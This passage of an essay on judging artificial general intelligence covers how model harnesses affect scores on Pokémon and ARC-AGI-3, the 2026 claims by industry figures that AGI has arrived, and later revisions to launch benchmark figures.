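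In a forum discussion of *The Batch*, the newsletter that published Ng's proposal, one user doubted that any task designed by a human could be truly novel. That may be right, but human workers also rely on familiar patterns, and a job such as call-centre work doesn't have to be new. It only has to be one that the developers could not prepare the system for, which is close to what Chollet wanted from a test of generalisation. If a judge always chose customer service, developers could soon prepare for it.

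Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, and one job is a very small sample of those tasks. A system that can do 70% of the jobs judges might choose has a 70% chance of passing a single trial, but only about a 3% chance of passing ten trials with independently chosen jobs. Ng does not set a number of jobs or judges. An AI company could afford ten jobs of several days each, and they would be much better evidence than one. The judges would also need to compare the system with several skilled people on each job, because a single professional might be having a bad week.

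Ng would be content if every system failed the test. He thinks companies often base claims that AGI is near on a much easier definition than the public has in mind, and that this misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to invest in. A failure would correct that impression, and he hopes it would also reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

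## Since 2025: Must the harness be built without human help?

Ng's test gives a machine and a professional the same computer and lets each decide how to use it. In most tests, a model works inside a harness that somebody has written for it, and people disagree about how much help that person may give the model. The disagreement became public in 2025, when two language models played Pokémon.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

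Early in 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and promoted its progress in *Pokémon Red*, an adventure game from the 1990s. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then got nearly twice as far in *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost the same game, in about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that nobody could tell which model was better, because the two had different help.

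David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude's harness, and Joel Z, an engineer with no connection to Google, built Gemini's. Both harnesses supplied screenshots with extra labels, facts read from the game's memory, space for notes, advice on how to play, and a second copy of the model to criticise the first. Gemini also got more detailed labels and a text map, a big advantage because both models were bad at reading the screen. Claude had a tool that walked it to any valid square on the screen, while Gemini had another copy of itself to plan routes, which one commenter noted could go halfway across a map.

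Joel Z kept changing his harness during the run. He added the route planner on April 14, and Gemini then solved a maze with it. He also told Gemini it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark. When someone asked why Gemini was ahead, he credited its better framework. Without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the first room.

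A small neural network trained only for *Pokémon Red* had already finished it in February 2025, so finishing the game did not in itself show generality. People were interested in the language models' attempts because nobody had built the models for the game, but each added aid made the whole system more specialized for it. A fair comparison would have needed at least ten full playthroughs under the same conditions, which might have taken a year.

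Later models needed less help. *on getting unstuck* attributes Gemini's completion of *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 to good scaffolding. Claude finished *Pokémon Red* in 2026, helped by scaffolding but also by successive models' better memory and spatial reasoning. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic has since reported that its Fable 5 model finished the remake *Pokémon FireRed* with a minimal, screenshot-based harness.

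### Five kinds of help

The help in these harnesses, and in those for the ARC-AGI-3 games, falls into five kinds.

| The harness supplies | Pokémon example | ARC-AGI-3 example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the task | Screenshots and a way to press buttons | The grid as text and a way to send actions |
| Memory | Notes and summaries of earlier play | Earlier reasoning or a log of every move |
| General tools | A second copy of the model as critic | A code interpreter and file search |
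| Task-specific advice | Tips on playing the game | Instructions for exploring unfamiliar grid games |
| A solution or solution method | A route planner | A recording of a person's winning moves |

These kinds of help can overlap. A label that identifies a door on a screenshot gives a model access to the game, but it also spares the model some of the work of recognizing what is on the screen. Still, a model given only access and memory must solve nearly all of the problem itself, unlike a model given a recorded solution, which has nothing left to solve.

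### Where ARC Prize drew the line

ARC Prize wanted its scores to reflect the model, not the people who had prepared it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers can fit a system to specific public games, or to this type of game in general, by training it on imitations or writing strategies into a harness. A high score would then partly measure the designers' intelligence. To show that a score on the public games can mean little, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying a person's moves.

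The official leaderboard therefore uses the same short prompt for every model and adds no tools. The paper calls this testing without a harness, although the software still sets the model's inputs and permitted actions. It defends the policy by arguing that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, went further in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, saying "AGI is not going to need a harness at all".

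Kamradt's claim can't be literally true, since a model with no software around it cannot press a key. A more plausible version is that an AGI could make its own harness. If an unfamiliar task called for notes or a special program, the AGI would write them itself.

In practice, Kamradt draws the line at the API, the interface through which customers' programs use a model. He accepts whatever a company runs behind its public API, because a commercial product has to serve many purposes. He rejects anything a person adds in front of it for the test, and would also reject a model specially tuned for ARC-AGI-3. The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on where a feature is, not what it does. A memory feature counts as part of the model if OpenAI runs it behind its API, but as a harness if a customer writes it.

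The paper predicts that developers will build the best harness ideas into the models themselves. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. Outside researchers first added this to existing models, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

The foundation also offers experimental evidence for its policy. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. The paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to other games. But TR87 was not one of the three games, so by the paper's own account, the Duke harness worked very well on one unseen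 game and failed on another. This is evidence that harnesses transfer unevenly, which is a weaker reason to exclude them all than if they did not transfer.

Even the official interface has changed. Around June 1, 2026, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may therefore explain some of the difference between the earliest scores and later ones.

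### The 36% score on the first day

Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claimed a score of 36.08% on the day the benchmark came out. The AI company ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness built with its own toolkit, Agentica. The system completed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 of the 25 public games for $1,005. Symbolica called the score unverified.

It compared this with the official score at the time for Opus 4.6 alone, which was 0.25% at a cost of $8,900. Official scores come only from the hidden games, which are harder, so the two numbers do not measure how much the harness helped, though it clearly helped a lot.

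Symbolica maintained that its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. Someone who had worked on early versions of Agentica, the toolkit behind the harness, answered that the toolkit was general but that any application of it needs instructions for its particular tools. This person described the experiment as giving the agent a simple way to play, but no solutions, and seeing how it did.

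Both descriptions could be accurate, since a general toolkit can contain very specific instructions. Other commenters said the prompts contained a lot of knowledge about the games. The prompts probably did not include the answers, because scores ranged from 97.6% on one game to 0.22% on another.

Later work suggests that the detailed instructions were not essential. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues at Duke (2026) recalculated Symbolica's score as 39.0% under the current scoring rules. Their own harness gave the model much less advice, in a prompt of about 30 lines, and scored 42.4% with the same model on the same games. They also knew the public games when they reported their results.

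One commenter in lairv's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* saw no need to ban harnesses, because the hidden games should penalise any that were too closely fitted to the public ones. That would work against advice about particular games, but less well against advice that suits the whole benchmark, such as to try every key once and watch for a shrinking bar, because the hidden games have the same controls and the same kind of grid.

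### What the official harness made models forget

A harness can also make a task harder. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to what happened between moves:

1. The model reasoned privately about the game and chose an action.
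2. The official harness discarded that reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again.
3. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the early moves and their results.

A board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and each takes at least one character, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 boards. By the end of a 200-move game, more than 150 earlier boards would have dropped out of the conversation, including those that showed what the keys did.

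OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced deletion with *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each change, so it is unclear which mattered more.

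The objection is fair, because the people who set the human baseline did not forget their plans after each move, and OpenAI already used these settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Sol could have kept its plans by writing them in its visible notes. But the official score then depended on how well a model wrote notes that would be its only memory, as well as on how well it learned a game.

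Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general API settings that all customers can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. Different companies' models would then run under different settings, which he considered acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

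The claim in The Decoder's headline is less secure because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2% on the hidden games. In the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the choice of games affects the score a lot.

### One model in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran a much better comparison. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 hidden games it uses for commercial models, with both its Standard harness and a new one, the Provider Adapter. The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction. ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort.

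| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by 35.9 points and cut the cost by about a third. With effort set to none, it raised the score by 61.5 points and more than halved the cost. The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from two different effort levels. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, but the adapter improved the score by more than 35 points at all six effort levels, which cannot plausibly be due to chance.

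The adapter supplies memory but none of the games' rules. Both harnesses used the same model and games, so the results show that Astra could work out nearly all of the games if it did not have to keep everything it needed in visible notes. Training on similar games might have raised its scores in both harnesses but would not easily explain the gap between them. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

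The comparison does not show which part of the adapter helped. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may have accounted for most of the improvement at that setting. ARC Prize could not check this, because it cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries forward. The results also do not show how much other companies' models would gain from their own memory features.

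TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with the same kind of memory.

These figures do not support TNW's headline. Giving Sol better memory would have added roughly 22 points, while replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added almost 55. Both the adapter and the model mattered a great deal. TNW also contrasts the assembled system that scored 99.9% with the model that OpenAI sells. But as TNW acknowledges, any developer can use the adapter's features, so customers can buy both parts.

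ARC Prize now reports both scores. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people keep their own memories between moves.

### From 30.16% to 100%

Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% at high effort, which ARC Prize verified on hidden games. It appeared to score much higher with other harnesses. NVIDIA reported 100% for the model in its Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system, and Strands Agents reported 99.95% with its own harness, which builds on Duke's.

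| System with Claude Opus 5 | Score | Games | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 30.16% | 55 hidden | ARC Prize |
| NVIDIA's AVO | 100% | 25 public | NVIDIA, with the official scoring software |
| Strands Agents | 99.95% | 25 public | Strands Agents, which published its code |

The 100% and 99.95% scores both come from easier games, whose contents had been public for months. NVIDIA's subheading says AVO raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but further down, the post correctly says that the effort setting and the evaluation also differed, and that readers should not treat the gap as a measure of AVO's contribution. Strands Agents makes the same comparison without mentioning that the games were different.

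Some published scores are also the best of several attempts. The Schema harness reached 99.0% on the public games by keeping the better of up to two runs on each game. In Fox and colleagues' harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but counting only its best run on each game would have raised its score to 60.1%.

AVO is still interesting because it was not built for games. NVIDIA first used it in a seven-day run to speed up programs for graphics chips. It stores what the model has learned, and a supervisor redirects the model if it gets stuck. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept this system and added a new interface that connected it to the games without describing their rules or goals. But NVIDIA took several ideas for that interface from VISTA, a harness already in use on ARC-AGI-3, so the setup as a whole was not independent of the benchmark.

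Astra's result makes it plausible that Opus 5, given good memory, would also do much better on the hidden games. Nobody has published a verified test of this, and a score near 100% on the public games cannot replace one.

### Aids that the model makes for itself

If an AGI could make its own harness, one way to look for progress is to give a model basic tools and see what harness it builds. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system in which the model edits its own instructions, stores memories, writes reusable programs called skills, and creates assistants for particular jobs. From time to time, the system makes a separate call to a model, which rereads the record of play and corrects all four.

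With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. Hermes, a general agent using the same model and a matching interface, scored 8.25% for $5,674, although it completed 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64. Hermes scored lower because it averaged 15.3 times the human number of actions on the levels it completed, while Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times on its own. Under the benchmark's squared formula, a level completed with 1.48 times the human number of actions earns about 46%, and one completed with 15.3 times earns less than half a percent.

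Continual Harness made 62% of its moves by running skills it had saved. Hermes wrote useful programs too, but almost never saved them, so it kept having to write them again. Saving useful programs seems to have mattered as much as being able to write them.

The model wrote the knowledge of each game, but people still designed the process by which it learned. Karten and his colleagues chose the four things the model could edit and decided when corrections would happen. They also made three changes for ARC-AGI-3, including one that started a correction whenever the model finished a level or lost.

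PRO-LONG, the Duke harness with the short prompt, gives the model less structure. It records every observation and action in a text file and lets the model search the file with ordinary programming tools. Fox and colleagues removed parts of this arrangement to see what each contributed to GPT-5.5's score on the public games:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| Programming tools but no log | 24.0% |
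| The log and a file reader | 23.1% |
| The log, a file reader and text search | 27.2% |
| The same, plus the programming language Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all the tools | 41.2% |

The model scored about as well with the tools but no log as it did with the log and only a file reader, and its score rose sharply when it could analyse the full log with code. The log and the tools are general aids that contain no advice on how to win. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has about 600 lines of instructions for building and updating a simulation of each game. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, but it used 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for. The 3.9-point difference between the two scores may be due to chance, since WorldModeler played each game only once and PRO-LONG's score has a margin of 3.5 points either way.

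Models in PRO-LONG often built simulations without being told to. In m0r0, a game in which the player controls two blocks in a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted the result of each move and searched for a route of more than 50 moves. The model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

The harness also helped in a very different game, NetHack, a long dungeon adventure in which death ends the game. The benchmark score estimates the chance that a human player who had got as far would go on to win. Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.6 play five games in a row. Its best score in five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This is better evidence that PRO-LONG is generally useful than results from more ARC-AGI-3 games would be.

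ARC Prize also watched GPT-6 Astra play in PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. When it met guards, it added a program for combat, and later one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. Nobody gave Astra these tools or told it that the game had patrols, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model can build specialised aids for an unfamiliar task. But a person supplied the log and the code interpreter, and the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

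### Four rules for what should count

The people in these disputes apply different rules about which aids a system may have. If they applied them strictly, they would reach different verdicts on the same results.

| Result on ARC-AGI-3 | Common interface only | General harness, fixed in advance | Only self-built aids | Whole system counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness, 62.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
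| Astra, Provider Adapter, 98.6% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 in AVO, 100% (public games) | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Continual Harness, 20.54% (public games) | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Replay of a person's moves, 100% (public games) | No | No | No | Yes |

A rule allowing **no aids beyond a common interface** makes models easy to compare and leaves designers little room to contribute, so a high score is strong evidence about the model. A low score is much weaker evidence, as Astra's results show. No interface is neutral. The Standard harness discards private reasoning, which hurts models that rely on it more than it hurts models that write good notes. Companies can also put aids behind their APIs, where the rule doesn't exclude them.

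A test could allow any general harness that people finalize before they see the tasks. This is close to what Chollet accepted in July. It allows memory and programming tools but excludes tips written after someone has played the games. It is hard to decide which harnesses are general, because developers who have seen 25 public games know a lot about the hidden ones. Testers could require developers to submit their harnesses before the test format is public, then run each one unchanged on several unrelated kinds of task. A harness tuned to grid games would lose its advantage, while a log and a code interpreter would probably remain useful.

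One possible rule is to allow only aids that the system builds itself. A model that writes its own maze solver has shown more than a model that receives one. But no system could satisfy the rule if it covered every aid, since even Astra needed a computer, a programming language and a way to send moves. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to task-specific aids. Even then, it doesn't clearly cover one AI helping another. Agno's *arc agi arcade* reports that a small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it received notes that a stronger model had written about what it had learned. No person gave the small model advice, but it did not work out the games by itself.

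**The whole assembled system is what counts.** intenex argues that if a harness lets a model almost perfectly solve a benchmark designed to measure progress towards AGI, the two together are effectively AGI. Users do get the combination, and it would be odd to ignore an ability because it comes partly from software. But the harness that replays a person's moves is also an assembled system with a perfect score on the public games, and it would fail on the first new one. If people have to write a new harness for each new kind of task, the system that can handle new tasks includes those people. Counting the whole system is therefore reasonable only if its builders stop changing it, harness included, before the test begins.

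That requirement seems the best of the four for judging generality, and the Standard score is a useful addition for comparing models. The requirement also treats machines more like people, who constantly rely on tools made by others. Nobody thinks an engineer is less intelligent because she did not invent algebra or build her computer. The people who made those things did not know which problem she would face, so they could not have solved it for her. The same is true of a notebook, a search tool or a code interpreter in a harness, but not of instructions written by someone who has already played the games, or of a chess engine in a chess test.

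## 2026: Claims that AGI has arrived, checked against earlier criteria

Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived must say what an AGI has to be able to do, even if everyone agrees on which harnesses to allow. Several people made such announcements in 2026, but few of them named a criterion written before the systems in question came out.

### Four criteria from memory

Around the turn of the year, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, checked the claim against that definition, by then several years old, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that the model still could not do some useful things, such as managing a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job. Failure at one task can't refute a claim about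 most work, but poor learning on the job would matter in a great many occupations.

*AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, followed in February 2026. Its author, Gordon, had been using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for a little over two weeks. He tried to reconstruct what he would have expected of an AGI in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, and arrived at four abilities:

- thinking, including novel reasoning
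- planning, including plans for actions nobody has envisioned before
- achieving goals, including intermediate goals it sets for itself
- being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can"

Gordon thought that the new models clearly had the first three abilities. He saw some room for doubt about flexibility, because the models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their harnesses for that failure. He called the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label. They lacked much of what people usually expect of AGI, such as continual learning and a robot body.

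The weakness of this argument is that Gordon wrote down his 2018 criteria in 2026. He may remember his old views correctly, but anyone in his position could easily recall the expectations that current models meet and forget the others. If someone chooses a criterion because existing systems satisfy it, those systems will pass whether or not they are AGIs. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so passing is almost no evidence of AGI. The last criterion is also very lenient, because a system could meet it by attempting most office tasks, even if it did them badly.

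Some readers had much worse experiences with the models. One could not get them to follow numbered instructions for extracting sections from books. Another was impressed by Opus 4.6 as a programmer but would bet against it outside code and mathematics. Gordon replied that he was not attempting a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI. He said he hoped the claim would make people act to reduce the risks of AI, which may be a good reason to publish a warning but is not evidence that AGI has arrived.

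An essay in *Nature* made a similar claim the same month. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

### Huang, Brockman and Forrester

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has used at least two criteria for AGI. In 2023 he defined it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to Find Way's blog post *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different definition, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. When Fridman asked whether this might be possible within five to 20 years, Huang answered, "I think it's now." Kahn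 (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion.

Fridman's criterion is fairly easy to check, and hardly any humans could meet it. But Huang was giving an opinion about what AI could do, and no AI is known to have built such a company. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a much smaller trial in which an AI ran a shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

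On September 3, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. But in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

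Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's words as a claim about history, not a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, yet people can now see that it began an era. This reading fits Brockman's remark about looking back in a couple of years and deciding that AGI was created at about this time, but it also means that nobody can test the claim yet.

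Three days later, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived." Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he also said Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and TechSpot (2026) suggested he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

The AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang and accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra meaningful progress and the best model the foundation had tested, but declined to call it AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single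 test for something general.

The research company Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that can act autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in four stages, starting with "competent" AGI between 2026 and 2030. It now considers that first stage reached.

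Forrester therefore can't have written its criteria to suit Astra. But a system could reach Forrester's lowest stage without meeting its definition, because the stage only requires acting effectively in one domain under close supervision, while the definition requires autonomy across domains. The word "competent" may also mislead readers who know the classification by Morris and colleagues, in which a Competent AGI matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

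Forrester's evidence is also weaker than its headline suggests. Forrester acknowledges that Astra's learning lasts for only one session and needed OpenAI's memory features, and that its collaboration is unreliable. As evidence of tool-building, it cites programs that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, in the same sentence as the 62.7% score. But ARC Prize saw Astra write such programs in PRO-LONG, which includes a code interpreter. The 62.7% score came from the Standard harness, which adds no tools.

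### Astra and the historical tests

On September 10, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities without comparable evidence, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was an AGI.

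The table below sorts the main proposals by what is publicly known about Astra itself.

| Test | Closest evidence | Status for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features | Tested; about human level with those features |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 98.5% and 95.0%, according to OpenAI | Tested; high scores, but no AGI threshold |
| Imitation game | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version | Earlier model only |
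| Lovelace test | Work by earlier GPT models | Earlier models only |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Marcus thinks Astra might manage one or two | Estimate; a pass requires eight |
| Employment test | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | No known trial; related tests only |
| Levels of AGI | No agreed list of tasks | Nobody can run it properly yet |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | None | No known trial |
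| Coffee test and robot student test | None | No known trial |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | None | No known trial |

(The Piaget-MacGyver Room is a proposal in which developers know what objects a room contains, but not what problem the testers will build from them.)

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a pass, but ARC Prize never set a score that would count as AGI.

Astra has no recorded failure on any of these tests, but this means little because most have no known trial and several have no pass mark. A low score on a related benchmark is not a failure on these tests either. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate business tasks with several steps, the best result in OpenAI's comparison was 41.4%. That score is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but nobody can say how far it falls short of that standard without a human score on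 the same tasks.

Diario TI rightly warns against assuming that a model lacks an ability because it hasn't been tested. It is also a mistake to assume that a model with excellent scores elsewhere would pass the tests it hasn't taken. Astra has no robot body, so it could not make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without a lot of additional equipment. It could attempt a university degree online today, and the main obstacle is that the trial would take years.

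### Results from different systems

If one system passes five of ten tests and another passes the other five, a checklist that counts every test passed by any AI will be complete, even though each system passed only half the tests. By this method, AI was already fairly broad in 1997, because one program could beat Kasparov and others could plan routes or translate simple sentences. The word "general" means that one system has all the abilities and can use them together.

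For Astra's results on the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society lists only "prior GPT evidence". An earlier model's pass is good evidence that a later model from the same company would pass, because later models are usually better, but sometimes they are worse. GPT-4 played chess less reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents.

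GPT-4.5 also passed the imitation game only when prompted to adopt a persona. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* found this with fewer than 300 participants. Repeating the experiment with Astra would be cheap compared with most of the benchmarks OpenAI ran, and would test what is now only assumed about its performance.

Results from one system can be attributed to another without readers noticing. Huxiu's summary of Astra's weaknesses says that its independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. METR, which measures such times, does not appear to have published any for Astra. A commenter on *AGI is Here* had already given 12 hours as the limit in a discussion of February's models, so the figures probably belong to an older model. They count against Astra, but they are as unreliable as borrowed figures in its favour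 would be.

Combining one model's scores from different settings can be like combining scores from several systems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's maximum score on each benchmark at any level of reasoning effort. Suppose a model scores 90% on a reasoning test and 60% on an office test at high effort, but 70% and 80% at low effort. A table of maximum scores would list 90% and 80%, which the model does not achieve together at either setting. OpenAI discloses the practice, and the differences may be small for most of its benchmarks. A profile of general ability should still come from one setting, or from a system that chooses its own setting.

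Combining several models is legitimate if they really work as one system. A company could put ten specialised models behind a single interface, with software that sends each request to the right one, and the assembly could take all ten tests. It might still fail tasks that need several abilities at once, such as playing a game while explaining the moves, and testers would discover this only by testing the assembly.

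### Launch scores that changed

OpenAI also changed some of the figures in its announcement after publishing it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers, some of which later changed again.

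| Score | First copy | After the page returned | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
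| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a lower rate is better. The temporary changes to the mathematics scores made Astra's lead look larger because its score stayed at 97.6%. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only about 40 problems, so the drop for Fable 5.1 equals about four problems. But the health scores of two Anthropic models went up. Sol's score on recent software flaws also rose, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. The pattern does not suggest that every change was meant to flatter Astra.

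OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are common. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. If a model's true score is 57% and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will average about 59.3%, even though the model is the same. Forlini did not find proof that OpenAI had done this. Reuel and Hardy also complained that the technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination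 test, so outsiders could not work out how much of the change was noise.

The change that reporters discussed most was to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft of the announcement and 99.9% in the published version. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results with the Provider Adapter, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher one, in line with its stated policy of reporting the maximum score.

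None of these revisions would change whether a system counts as AGI or as narrow. The choice of test matters far more. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, while Live Science reports 51% on an independent test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Live Science also treats the firm's overall index as contradicting OpenAI's results, because Astra scored about the same as Sol and lower than Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement had included that index, with 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1, but gave more prominence to the tests on which Astra led.

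### What counts as moving the goalposts?

When someone refuses to call Astra an AGI, supporters often reply that sceptics always move the goalposts. People use this accusation for several different situations:

- Someone drops a criterion after a machine meets it, or is about to.
- Someone adds a new criterion as machines approach or meet the old one.
- Someone had already said that meeting the criterion would not be enough.
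- Different people hold different criteria, and a machine has met only some of them.

In the last two situations, nobody has changed position. Dropping or adding a criterion does change a position, but this can be justified if the way the machine passed shows that the test was easier to pass without general intelligence than people had thought.

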